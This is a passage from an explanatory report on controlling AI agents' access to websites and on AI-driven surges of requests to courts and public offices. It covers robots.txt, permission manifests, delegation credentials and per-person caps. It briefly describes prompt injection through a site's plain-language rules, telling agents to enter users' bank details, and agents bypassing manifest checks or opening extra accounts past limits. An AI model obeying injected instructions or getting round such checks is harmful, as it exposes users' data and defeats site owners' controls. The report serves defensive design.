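Published rules have the longer history. Websites have used robots.txt since 1994, and the IETF made the format a standard in 2022. According to *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a post to an IETF mailing list, one early purpose was to keep robots from setting things off by accident, such as moving a camera or changing a mailing list. A council could use it in the same way:

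```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /permits/apply
Crawl-delay: 30
```

The first line applies the rules to every program. The second marks the application pages as off limits, and the third sets a 30-second wait between requests. Many sites set such a delay, although it is not part of the official standard. The format cannot express a rule that allows an agent to fill in a form but not send it.

Jesus and Morrison report in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* that Cloudflare found a robots.txt file on 78% of the popular websites it scanned in April 2026, nearly all written for search engines. The file may not reflect what the site's owner wants. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing software and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of these files. The mailing-list post describes a deputy librarian at the US Library of Congress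 who couldn't get an exclusion removed from the library's own website, although the exclusion was not library policy.

### How far programs comply with robots.txt

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the rules on a busy university website every two weeks and recorded how bots responded. The table shows the share of behaviour that complied with each rule, for all bots and for three kinds: ClaudeBot, which collects pages for Anthropic; ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT; and headless browsers, which run without a visible window.

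| Rule | All bots | ClaudeBot | ChatGPT-User | Headless browsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 seconds between pages | 62% | 48% | 91% | 4% |
| Visit only one part of the site | 31% | 100% | 13% | 28% |
| Stay off the whole site | 26% | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The 62% probably overstates compliance, because many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before the rule existed. Under the strictest rule, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. Headless browsers, which are technically the closest to an agent that fills in forms, complied least. But most of those in the study were probably collecting pages in bulk, so the figures are weak evidence of how an agent renewing one resident's permit would behave.

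In *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on two websites they controlled and logged the requests that followed. Anthropic's Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. They saw no robots.txt requests from ChatGPT-User, and none they could trace to the xAI program, which identifies itself as an ordinary browser. Both sites allowed every crawler, so the study did not test whether these programs obey a ban, although a program that never reads a site's rules can follow them only by chance.

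OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit. This is reasonable for reading a page, since the rules were written for programs that crawl the web on their own. It is less convincing for an agent that submits forms, because an accidental application causes the council the same work whether or not a person started the visit.

Chen and colleagues also found that no service waited when a server sent `Retry-After`, a header that specifies how long to wait before trying again. This suggests that hourly limits may not work if they rely on agents to count their own requests.

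### Rules for clicking and submitting

The refusals described in the previous section also occur on merchant sites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports visits to 555 of these sites by two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), and the share was 43% among the 35 travel sites.

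Marro and colleagues proposed agent-permissions.json in January 2026 as an alternative to such blocking. It is a manifest, a file in which a site lists what agents may do on its pages. The site publishes it at a fixed address, and an individual page can link to its own version. The file has up to four parts:

- `metadata` gives the version, date and author.
- `resource_rules` say which parts of a page an agent may read, click or submit, and on what conditions.
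- `action_guidelines` state broader rules in plain language, such as a ban on sending unsolicited messages.
- `api` points to programming interfaces that the agent should use instead of the page where it can.

This manifest lets an agent read a permit portal and draft an application, but requires a person to confirm before the agent sends it. The names are invented, as is the verb `fill_field`, because the paper lists only some of the possible verbs.

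```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-05",
    "author": "Example Council"
  },
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "fill_field", "selector": "#permit-form input",
      "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#save-draft",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
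        { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#send-application",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#permit-form",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Invent an answer the resident has not given." }
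  ],
  "api": [
    { "type": "openapi",
      "endpoint": "https://council.example/permits/openapi.yaml",
      "description": "Permit drafts and application status" }
  ]
}
```

Each `selector` uses CSS notation to identify part of the page, with `*` meaning everything. The agent may save up to ten drafts an hour. Two rules cover sending because an agent can click the button or tell the browser to submit the form directly, and a rule for one might not cover the other.

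The software that controls the agent's browser can check the resource rules. When the language model tries to click "Send", the software looks up the button in the manifest and asks the user before carrying out the click. This works even if the model fails to apply the rule or was never given it. The plain-language guidelines are less dependable because they are only added to the model's instructions.

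A manifest like agent-permissions.json could have stopped the false police tip, since the model wasn't trying to get around a restriction. If the police had required human confirmation, and Anthropic's software had checked for such a rule, the test would have stopped at the form because there was no user to ask.

A reckless agent that can write and run its own code may be able to send the form without using the software that checks the manifest. A user who wants to file a hundred false complaints can turn the check off.

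### Who would follow the manifest

Marro and colleagues deliberately left enforcement out of agent-permissions.json. They argue that small sites couldn't afford it and that enforcement methods will change faster than the rules. Each site would still have to block rule-breaking agents by whatever means it can afford.

The argument for expecting compliance with agent-permissions.json is that common tools for building agents could check manifests automatically. Developers would then have to choose to ignore them, and a company that did so would risk damage to its reputation and more blocking. This is plausible for large operators, but OpenAI's treatment of robots.txt shows that even they may decide a rule doesn't apply to their product.

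The council would also struggle to tell which agents follow the rules. The most important rule in the permit manifest, that an agent must get the resident's confirmation before sending the application, is the hardest to check. The council can see that someone has saved forty drafts in an hour, but it can't see whether the agent asked the resident first.

Plain-language guidelines also create a risk for agents, because a malicious website could use them for prompt injection, for example by telling every visiting agent to enter its user's bank details. Marro and colleagues therefore advise developers to treat the file as untrusted. A council should put its important rules in the structured part, which software can apply without exposing the model to instructions written by a stranger.

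There is little evidence about how well the manifest works. Its designers built a Python library that reads the file and a tool that writes one from instructions such as "don't let agents register an account". These show that the format is workable, but the paper reports no tests with agents and no adoption figures.

Related formats have spread slowly. Jesus and Morrison found that 4% of sites stated in robots.txt how AI may use their content. Fewer than 15 sites had either of two newer files that help agents find a site's interfaces. They don't mention checking for agent-permissions.json. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues examined about four million domains in *From robots.txt to ai.txt* and found that permission files made for AI were only beginning to appear.

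Developers also have to guess which format will last. *agents-txt* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, describes a rival file and expires on 14 December 2026 unless renewed. *terms.txt* (2026) calls robots.txt and several of its successors "declarations with nothing behind them".

Bandara and colleagues say their own version, agents.txt, is "not an honor system" because the server applies the rules. In their example, a personal agent may use 100,000 tokens a day, a subscriber's agent needs proof of delegation, and a "malicious-bot" is blocked with `allow: false`. But the server chooses the entry partly from what the agent says about itself, and a malicious bot will not identify itself as one. Of these rules, only the one for subscribers is hard to evade, because it requires a credential.

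### A short-lived key for one agent

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a website that enforces the user's limits itself. The user decides what personal data each agent may see and assigns the agent a high, medium or low level of trust. A separate service called Auth issues the keys. The login works like this:

1. The user asks Auth for a key for an agent with a given trust level. Auth creates the key and sends the user its ID number.
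2. The user passes the ID to the agent, which requests the key from Auth. Auth checks that the agent belongs to the right group and that no agent has already collected the key.
3. The agent opens the website's login page, which shows a random 32-digit number.
4. The agent combines the number with the key to calculate a code, and sends the code and the key's ID to the website.
5. The website gets the same key from Auth and repeats the calculation. If the two codes match, it lets the agent in.

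If the key is k and the random number is n, the agent sends

r = HMAC(k, n)

where HMAC is a standard function whose result is practically impossible to predict without k. The agent proves that it has the key without sending it to the website. Someone who copies r can't use it for a later login, because the website will show a different number.

The session lasts two hours for a high-trust agent, one hour for a medium-trust agent and five minutes for a low-trust agent. Whenever the agent requests data, the website checks the user's settings. In the experiment, a low-trust agent could read an email address, but the website refused its request for a phone number. This check doesn't use a language model, so the agent can't get past it by persuasion.

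The website also has a "critical task", a mock purchase that shows what a highly trusted agent can do. The agent retrieves the user's address, phone number and card details, then enters them with the name of the item. This is risky because an agent that follows a malicious instruction could send the card details elsewhere. It would be safer for the website to keep the card number and let the agent order without seeing it.

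Kim and Kim tested logins, data limits, refused keys and expired sessions, with five trials for each condition. Every valid request succeeded and every invalid one failed. Agents took between 127 and 140 seconds on average to reach the data they were allowed to see. Everything ran on one supercomputer, so these times exclude network delays, but Kim and Kim's formula suggests that delays of 50 milliseconds per message would add only about half a second.

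The experiment is good evidence that the parts work together and that a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, can complete the login. Five trials would be far too few to judge a language model's behaviour, but the small number matters less here because ordinary code makes the access decisions and should give the same answer each time.

A mock site can't show whether real people would choose sensible limits, or how a council would replace a lost key for someone locked out of their account. The researchers also didn't test an agent that was misled after being given permission. The mock purchase was a demonstration, not one of the four things they measured, so the results don't show how often a trusted agent would buy the wrong item.

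A public service would also need to adjust the time limits. A slow agent might run out of time halfway through a long benefit form, while a fast script could send hundreds of requests in the same five minutes. A council that wants to prevent a flood of applications should limit the number of submissions as well as the length of the session.

### Delegation through existing logins

Few councils could run their own key service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for login. OAuth 2.0 lets someone give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without handing over the airline password. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is, so they can sign in to one website with an account from another company.

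The proposal uses three digital tokens. An ID token from the login provider identifies the resident, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The resident signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. The council can then check, for example, that this resident authorised this agent to draft a permit application until six o'clock.

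A signed delegation could also help if a resident later denies having authorised an application, because it gives the council evidence of actual permission. The council would then have to rely less on apparent authority, a legal doctrine under which a person can be bound by someone who reasonably appears to act for them, even if they never gave permission. South and colleagues note that courts have yet to settle how such rules apply to AI agents.

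The difficult part is describing the permission. It can be described as a task, such as "renew my parking permit", or as a set of resources, such as "the permit form in this account, but not the payment page". Software can enforce limits on resources much more reliably. With the limit in this example, an agent that falls for a malicious instruction still can't open the payment page. South and colleagues therefore recommend basing permissions on resource limits.

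One proposal is for a language model to turn a user's plain-language instructions into exact rules for the user to approve. This is easier than writing the rules by hand, but the model may misunderstand the instructions, and the user may miss the mistake in a long list. A council could avoid much of this risk by offering a few fixed choices, such as "read my permits", "prepare an application" and "send one application", with the narrowest selected by default.

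An agent can still make mistakes within well-chosen limits. For example, an agent with permission to renew a parking permit can pick the wrong zone, so the council also needs a way to correct the application.

Privacy is a more serious objection. The login provider may learn which services a person's agent visits, and visits to a benefits office or clinic can reveal a lot. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative. The user holds signed statements and shows each website only the ones it needs, so no single provider handles every login. Verifiable credentials protect privacy better, but there is less ready-made software for renewing and cancelling permissions.

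### What each approach demands

| | Manifest | Session key | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The website | Mainly the user | The user |
| What enforces them | The agent's software | The website | The website |
| What the council must provide | One file, kept up to date | User accounts and a key service | User accounts and a trusted login provider |
| Evidence so far | Two working tools, no trial with agents | Five trials per condition on a mock site | A detailed design, no trial |

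Any council can afford to publish a manifest, which suits forms that need no login. If the Philadelphia police required a delegation token for tips, they would drive away witnesses who want to stay anonymous. A credential is worth the extra expense for a permit or benefit account, where the resident already logs in, because the server can refuse any request the credential doesn't cover.

Published rules and limited credentials can work together. South and colleagues suggest using robots.txt to direct agents to a separate entrance where they can present credentials, and the `api` part of an `agent-permissions.json` manifest could do the same.

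However, a credential limits only an agent that uses it. Jesus and Morrison point out that some people let an agent use a browser where they are already logged in. The council then sees the resident's own session, and the agent has all the resident's rights. Many people will prefer this because it needs no setup, and South and colleagues concede that approving an agent separately at each service is a burden. The council can make the separate entrance more attractive by keeping the approval process short and letting agents save drafts there.

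### Human confirmation that the server can check

The manifest relies on the agent to ask the user for confirmation. The council can instead enforce this in its own system, even for agents that ignore the manifest, by accepting drafts but not final submissions from an agent's credential. When a draft is ready, the server sends the resident a summary, and the resident logs in and submits the application.

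To cover agents that use the resident's own browser session, the council would have to require a fresh confirmation from everyone, such as a fingerprint check on the resident's phone. This adds a step for people who filled in the form themselves and have just read it, which is easier to justify for a change of bank details than for a parking permit. A later section covers how a shop can check a signed spending limit for purchases.

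Asking for approval too often also defeats its purpose, since South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. An agent that drafts a form should therefore be able to save it without asking, and the resident should see one request at the end that lists the answers that have consequences. If the request lists "Zone B, 12 months, £90", a resident who lives in zone C has a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

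Some residents use an agent because they can't manage a screen, so requiring them to confirm on a phone screen could stop them at the last step. The council should let them confirm by voice call or through a helper they have named in advance.

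## AI-assisted surges in requests to government services

The safeguards described so far apply to agents that visit a website directly. In most known surges of AI-assisted requests to public services, people had a chatbot write a complaint or court application and then sent it themselves. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases of such surges and looks at how governments responded.

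### More requests and longer ones

Schmitz and colleagues define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. They count consumer chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search. A resident who copies a chatbot's letter into an email can therefore add to a flood, even though no agent has visited the council's website.

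"Quantitative" flooding is a rise in the number of requests, and "qualitative" flooding is a rise in their complexity. A service's workload is roughly the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. If a complaints office receives 20% more letters and each takes 25% longer to answer, its workload rises by 50%. Limiting how many letters each person can send would not reduce the time each letter takes to answer.

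Economists often assume that a person submits a request when

pB > c

where p is the chance of success, B is what success is worth, and c is the cost in money, time and worry. A chatbot lowers c by explaining the rules and writing the text, and it may raise p by making a better case. Cheaper submission has raised demand before. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect the highest risk at services where success is worth a lot and the difficulty of applying has kept people away, such as courts and tax offices.

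### From 2,288 services to 84 cases

The researchers searched 12 countries for 13 kinds of service, from benefits to public consultations. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected, and the first author passed 2,210 of them on for investigation. One model then gathered evidence on each service and another reviewed it, for up to five rounds, before the author decided whether to include it. Each case had to meet three criteria:

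1. There is a specific, plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper, such as by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
2. An official statement or action, or another good source, shows that demand has changed in a way that fits this explanation. Rising numbers alone are not enough.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source, such as an established news outlet, attributes the change to AI.

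Fewer than 4% of the candidates passed. Most of the others failed because nobody had publicly blamed AI for them. The 84 cases that passed came from 11 jurisdictions. Courts and legal services accounted for 19, regulatory complaints for 10 and benefits for 9.

Officials said AI was involved in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), while only outside sources said so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, the main mechanism was AI's ability to generate text with little effort. The researchers recorded an increase in the number of requests in 60% of cases, in their complexity in 90%, and in both in 50%. Most of the people involved acted in good faith, but some did not, such as people in Brazil who used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits.

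The study can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. A case qualified only if someone blamed AI, so the 69% measures how often that person was an official, not how often the official was right. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many independent sources are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. But officials in different countries read similar news about AI, so their explanations may be less independent than they seem.

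Schmitz and colleagues saw no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Software that looks for an agent's typing or mouse movements would have missed nearly all of these requests, because a person was at the keyboard. That person could also have solved a CAPTCHA. Holding the requests would not have helped much, since staff would still have had to read them all.

However, agents may already be submitting forms unnoticed. An official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a 40-page letter, but a form with a name, a date and three ticked boxes looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. Because the study relies on what officials noticed, it is skewed towards cases with a lot of text.

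### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions, health insurance and support for disabled people. Individual claimants pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026), a survey by a judges' journal found that ordinary cases rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent ones by 47%. In an urgent case, the claimant asks for a temporary order because waiting for a full decision would cause serious harm, such as losing their home.

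*Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), the annual report of Hesse's higher social court (Hessisches Landessozialgericht), gives more detailed figures for the state's seven lower courts.

| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 23,289 | 23,245 | 17,067 | 20,330 |
| Cases closed | 22,036 | 23,758 | 18,422 | 19,851 |
| Open at the end of the year | 29,099 | 35,607 | 25,769 | 26,254 |

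New cases rose by 19% in 2025 but stayed below the level of every year from 2016 to 2020. In the first quarter of 2026, the courts received 6,138 cases, 46% more than a year earlier, and 23% of them were urgent, up from an average of 15% in 2025.

The Hessian court says private claimants now use AI everywhere and that their filings have become far longer than average. Judges have to read and check all of it, including false factual claims and incorrect references to rulings. When a judge asks a question, the claimant may reply with another long AI-written text that only partly answers it and adds new errors. Some claimants trust the chatbot's view of the law more than the court's.

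The court gives AI as only one cause of the increase. It also cites the rising cost of living, and it expects welfare reforms to bring more cases. In the court's figures, cases about basic income for jobseekers rose by 42% in 2025, while cases about accident insurance did not rise. AI alone can't explain this difference, because people with accident claims can use the same chatbots.

Nobody counts AI-written court filings. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that claimants rarely label them, so judges estimate from experience. They believe AI helps write a considerable share of filings in basic-income cases, especially when claimants have no lawyer, but matters less in areas such as pensions. The German federal government told the Bundestag that it had no concrete findings on a current increase in AI-written filings in other branches of the courts.

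### Complaints, information requests and consultations

In Britain, the length of submissions seems to be a bigger problem than their number. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, says a body representing local government lawyers believes most complaints are now ten times as long as before. The longest complaint the body knows of was about 200 pages. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information (FOI) requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak.

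The UK's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued guidance in May 2026. The guidance describes requests that are "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*. ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* offers a short text that public bodies can put on their websites to ask people who use AI to check that the final wording "reflects your actual information needs". The text doesn't discourage anyone from making a request, and it may help someone whose chatbot has turned one question into thirty. People who email a request without first visiting the page won't see it.

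*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that complaints about banks and lenders to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had risen fivefold by September 2026. Chen attributes the increase to ordinary people using AI, not to bad actors. The article is a news site's account, not the bureau's own analysis, and a count of complaints can't show how people wrote them, so it is better evidence of the increase than of its cause.

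In 2025, Australia's government considered bringing back fees for federal FOI requests, citing a wave of AI-generated submissions. Opposition politicians attacked the changes as undemocratic. A fee is especially awkward here because people use FOI requests to scrutinise the government that would set it.

Japanese authorities blocked submissions by network address during a public consultation on the country's energy plan. This works quickly against one person who sends hundreds of comments from home. But everyone in an office or university may share an address, so the block can stop people who have sent nothing from commenting. The person responsible can also get around it by switching to a phone's mobile connection.

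Officials running a consultation can also group a thousand comments that make the same point and answer them once, because a consultation is not a vote. A court can't do this with a thousand people who have each lost their rent payments, because each of them needs a decision.

### What governments have tried

Governments responded explicitly to flooding in 56% of the 84 cases, often with mild measures such as advice on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues group the stronger measures by type and give totals for three of the types.

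| Response | Cases | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | 14 (17%) | Fees, caps, appointments in person, closed online channels | Keeps out people with a right to the service |
| Redesign the service | 13 (15%) | Structured forms, identity checks | Large changes can take years |
| Use AI in processing | 21 (25%) | Sorting letters, analysing comments, detecting fake certificates | Errors, and legal limits on automated decisions |

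A fourth option is to reduce what people can gain by applying, for instance by cutting a benefit or narrowing who qualifies. That would reduce demand however good agents become, but it would also take money from people who never used an agent. Governments may still be tempted, because they often budget on the assumption that many eligible people won't apply. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up.

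The study doesn't measure how well any of these responses worked. Schmitz and colleagues expect them to stop most flooding because similar measures were enough to manage earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns. That expectation is reasonable for fees and closed channels, but less certain for word limits or identity checks, which still let people submit.

**Structured forms.** A form for challenging a benefit decision might ask for the date of the decision, the amount in dispute, the reason the decision is wrong and what the claimant wants instead, with a 300-word limit on each of the last two answers. The software can check the case number immediately. Some British public bodies have introduced word limits or fixed templates, and *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a Welsh council has rewritten its complaints policy.

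A word limit is one of the few obstacles that AI makes easier to deal with, since a chatbot can shorten a letter as easily as it lengthened it. People who write without help may find the limit harder to meet, and some problems can't be explained in 300 words, so the form should allow attachments and offer a phone number. A short form is also easier for a browser agent to complete, and staff can no longer recognize AI-written requests by their long-winded prose. For most offices, the reading time saved on every request outweighs these drawbacks.

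**Digital identity.** If people log in with a government identity, the office can fill in details it already holds and automatically limit how many requests each person makes. The next section covers these limits and how people get around them. Over 100 jurisdictions have a digital identity system, though the quality varies greatly. Identity checks would have done little to reduce the surge in Hesse if it came mainly from people who each brought one case, and they don't shorten filings. As with personhood credentials, the office would have to keep another way to submit requests for people who can't use a digital identity.

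Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht suggests using it to reduce long filings to the essential facts and to check whether the rulings they cite exist. Checking citations is safer than summarising because a clerk can confirm the result in a database. A summary might leave out a sentence on page 60 saying that the claimant will be evicted on Friday. Staff should therefore be able to see the original beside the summary, and the software should separately flag deadlines and threats to health or housing.

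### Fees and equal access

Governments under pressure tend to turn first to fees and other friction because these can take effect within weeks. In November 2026, the justice ministers of Germany's states called for action against AI-generated urgent applications, which the taz reported might include a "protective fee". *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the fee as a contribution to costs for urgent applications written with AI. Saxony's justice minister is also considering a fee after courts there received claims of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

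A fee for AI-written applications alone would be very hard to apply fairly. The courts can't reliably identify them, and a claimant who writes long, formal letters unaided might have to pay because a judge guessed wrong. The fee would also penalise people for using the only help they can get.

The Hessian court proposes a general fee, with legal aid for people who can't afford it. It argues that claimants bring some hopeless or even absurd cases because they now risk nothing by suing, and that other German courts charge fees and still give poor people access. This is the best argument for a fee, but a fee discourages small claims whether or not they are weak.

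A court fee can deter strong claims for small sums without deterring weak claims for large ones. If the fee is €50, a claimant with a 90% chance of recovering €40 can expect to gain only €36, so it makes sense to give up the claim. A claimant with a 5% chance of winning €5,000 can expect €250 on average and will still file. Refunding the fee to winners would make the first claim worthwhile again, but only for someone who can spare €50 until the court decides, which takes almost 21 months for an ordinary case in Hesse.

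Legal aid solves part of this. More than half of the additional cases in Hesse in 2025 concerned means-tested benefits, so many of those claimants would be poor enough to qualify. The fee would raise little money from them and deter them mainly because they would have to apply for legal aid. German legal aid also requires a reasonable prospect of success, which could filter out hopeless claims, but a judge would have to read each claim to decide that.

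The court also expects fees to lead to better pay for lawyers, who would then take more of these cases, keep the filings short and talk clients out of hopeless cases. Claimants struggle to find a lawyer because lawyers' flat rates are low, and the court is sure that this difficulty is one reason they turn to AI. The state could raise those rates without charging claimants. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that Harald Thomé of Tacheles, an association for unemployed people, proposes at least doubling them for urgent cases.

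Some friction falls on intermediaries rather than the people they represent. In the Netherlands, companies collect fees for filing objections to property valuations on owners' behalf. A reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request. Homeowners can still object, but the companies earn less from filing objections in bulk.

### When the extra claims are valid

A rise in requests may mean that more people are getting what they were already legally entitled to. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) points out that many public services have long rationed access through processes that take time or expertise not everyone has. If a chatbot removes that obstacle, the new claimants are using rights they already had, not abusing the system. The state previously saved money because they didn't claim.

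Figures from Germany's jobcentres, which pay basic income, support this view. Sell reports that jobcentres faced 125% more urgent court cases from January to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025. About a third of the lawsuits that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction of the jobcentre's decision, as did between a quarter and a third of the formal objections, which claimants make before going to court. In 51% of the successful objections, the jobcentre had made an error or failed to do something it should have.

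The Hessian courts report a much lower success rate. Claimants fully or partly won 16% of the lawsuits that a judge decided. But judges decided only 22% of lawsuits, so the 16% leaves out many claimants who got something through a settlement or because the authority gave in.

Neither figure separates AI-assisted claims from others, so the extra claims could still be weaker than the old ones. As a rough check, claimants in Saxony won at least partly in 24.4% of the urgent cases that judges decided in 2025, down from 26.1% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. If Saxony's urgent cases had grown by the national 47% and every extra one had failed, the rate would have dropped to about 18%. The rate has varied much more than this in other years, and it too leaves out settlements, so it can't prove that the new claims are sound, but it doesn't suggest that nearly all of them are hopeless.

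Even valid claims take time that a court may not have. Courts handle urgent cases first, so a sudden increase in claims delays the rest. The judges' association NRV (2026) warns that claimants may have to wait longer because courts must carefully examine AI-written arguments, including invented ones. A person with a good case and a two-page letter can be delayed while the court reads someone else's 300-page submission.

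So far the courts have mostly kept up. Hesse's courts closed 8% more cases in 2025 with the same 82 judges' posts, but their backlog grew by 2%. The president of Duisburg's social court attributes the jump in urgent cases there largely to AI, yet Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) shows that the average case length fell from 14.8 months to 13.65.

This may not last. If Hesse kept receiving cases at the rate of early 2026 and closed no more than in 2025, its backlog would grow by about 4,700 cases a year, or 18%. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, warned in an August interview that the increase could block the courts (Rath 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). Hiring judges takes time, so a court may need a way to limit its work in the meantime.

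An agency short of capacity would do better to make each claim quicker to handle than to make claiming harder for everyone. If half of the successful objections result from jobcentres' own failures, better decisions would reduce disputes without turning anyone away. When one objection reveals a mistake in a standard calculation, the jobcentre can correct every affected file instead of waiting for each person to object. Likewise, a public body that receives the same FOI request fifty times can publish the answer.

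For the claims that remain, the NRV proposes online access to the social courts with built-in help, modelled on pilot projects in the civil courts. An online form would guide claimants through the facts a judge needs, so they would have less reason to ask a chatbot for a legal brief. People who can't use the form should still be able to dictate their claim to court staff, which the social court in Frankfurt has begun to offer by video.

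## Limits per person: ticket sales, research grants and bug reports

When a few people send a large share of the submissions, a receiving system can cap how many each person may send without affecting everyone else. Ticket sellers have used such caps for years, and brokers have built businesses on getting around them. Stock exchanges also limit orders, as a later section explains.

### How a token bucket works

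The token bucket is a common way to throttle submissions. The server keeps a balance of tokens for each source, takes one token for each submission, and adds new tokens at a steady rate up to a maximum. Suppose a council gives each resident a bucket that holds five tokens and gains one an hour. The limit doesn't affect a resident who applies for permits for three cars in one evening. A faulty agent that sends the form every second gets five applications through, then one an hour.

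If the bucket holds b tokens and gains r tokens an hour, the most a source can send in t hours is

b + rt

which is 5 + 24 = 29 in a day. A plain limit of 29 a day gives less protection, because the same agent could send 29 applications just before midnight and 29 just after, or 58 in about a minute.

When the bucket is empty, the server can hold a submission instead of refusing it. A benefits office, for example, could record when the extra form arrived and process it once a token is available, so that the claimant doesn't miss a deadline because an agent used up the tokens.

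### The price of another identity

The server also needs something to count, and each choice has a different weakness.

| What the server counts | How someone gets more | Honest people it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Rents proxies, which pass on requests from other addresses | People in a shared office, library or home |
| Account | Signs up again with a new email address | Someone who keeps work and private accounts |
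| Payment card | Generates virtual card numbers | Couples who share a card |
| Phone number | Buys SIM cards and puts them in a SIM box, which receives codes for all of them | Families who share a phone |
| Verified person | Pays or persuades someone else to take part | People without identity documents |

Suppose a system accepts k submissions per identity and a new identity costs c. Someone with a budget B can buy B/c identities and send

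kB/c

submissions. If the cap is six and an account costs 10 cents, $100 buys 6,000 submissions. Halving the cap still allows 3,000, but raising the cost of an identity to $10 leaves only 60. A cap is therefore only as strong as identities are costly.

This applies to people trying to evade the cap, but a cap can stop an honest mistake even if accounts are free. Ticketmaster's menu, for example, only goes up to the ticket limit, so an agent that misreads "four" as "fourteen" can't place the order. A reckless agent is harder to stop, because it might open a second account when the first reaches its limit.

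### How brokers get around ticket limits

For many popular concerts, sellers such as Ticketmaster limit each customer to a maximum of between four and eight tickets. Ticketmaster looks for people with several accounts by comparing names, email and billing addresses, network addresses, cookies and card numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has accused several brokers of getting around these checks.

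The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes how Elite Events, a broker in Georgia, recruited hundreds of ticket buyers, many of them in countries such as Egypt and the Philippines. One of these "pullers", as the company called them, opened 28 Ticketmaster accounts, each with a different email address. Elite Events supplied virtual card numbers and proxies. A browser that could run many accounts at once cost $175 a month. The company's written tips included moving the full stops in a Gmail address, which makes the address look new to a website but still delivers mail to the same inbox.

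The FTC alleges that another broker, Key Investment Group in Maryland, used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six. The accounts averaged 5.6 tickets each, which is within the limit, so checking each account separately would have revealed little wrong.

Brokers go to this trouble because it is profitable. *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reports on a federal lawsuit against REPS & Co., a San Diego broker that allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets to one concert and made $833,323 in profit. That is about $641 per account, so the cap would have deterred the company only if an extra account had cost more than that.

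Checking identity documents would raise brokers' costs, but they could still pay real people to buy for them. Elite Events' job advertisements promised $400 to $600 for 80 to 120 tickets in a good week, or about $5 a ticket. But at six tickets per person, REPS would have needed at least 1,271 different people for the Beyoncé concert, instead of a few workers with dozens of accounts each. An AI agent could do a puller's work for less than $5 a ticket, but it couldn't supply another verified person.

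According to the FTC, Ticketmaster decided against third-party identity verification in 2021 because it was "too effective". An internal review had found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. Ticketmaster earns fees when brokers resell tickets on its platform, so it may lose money by enforcing its ticket limit. A public office rarely has this conflict of interest.

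### What the BOTS Act forbids

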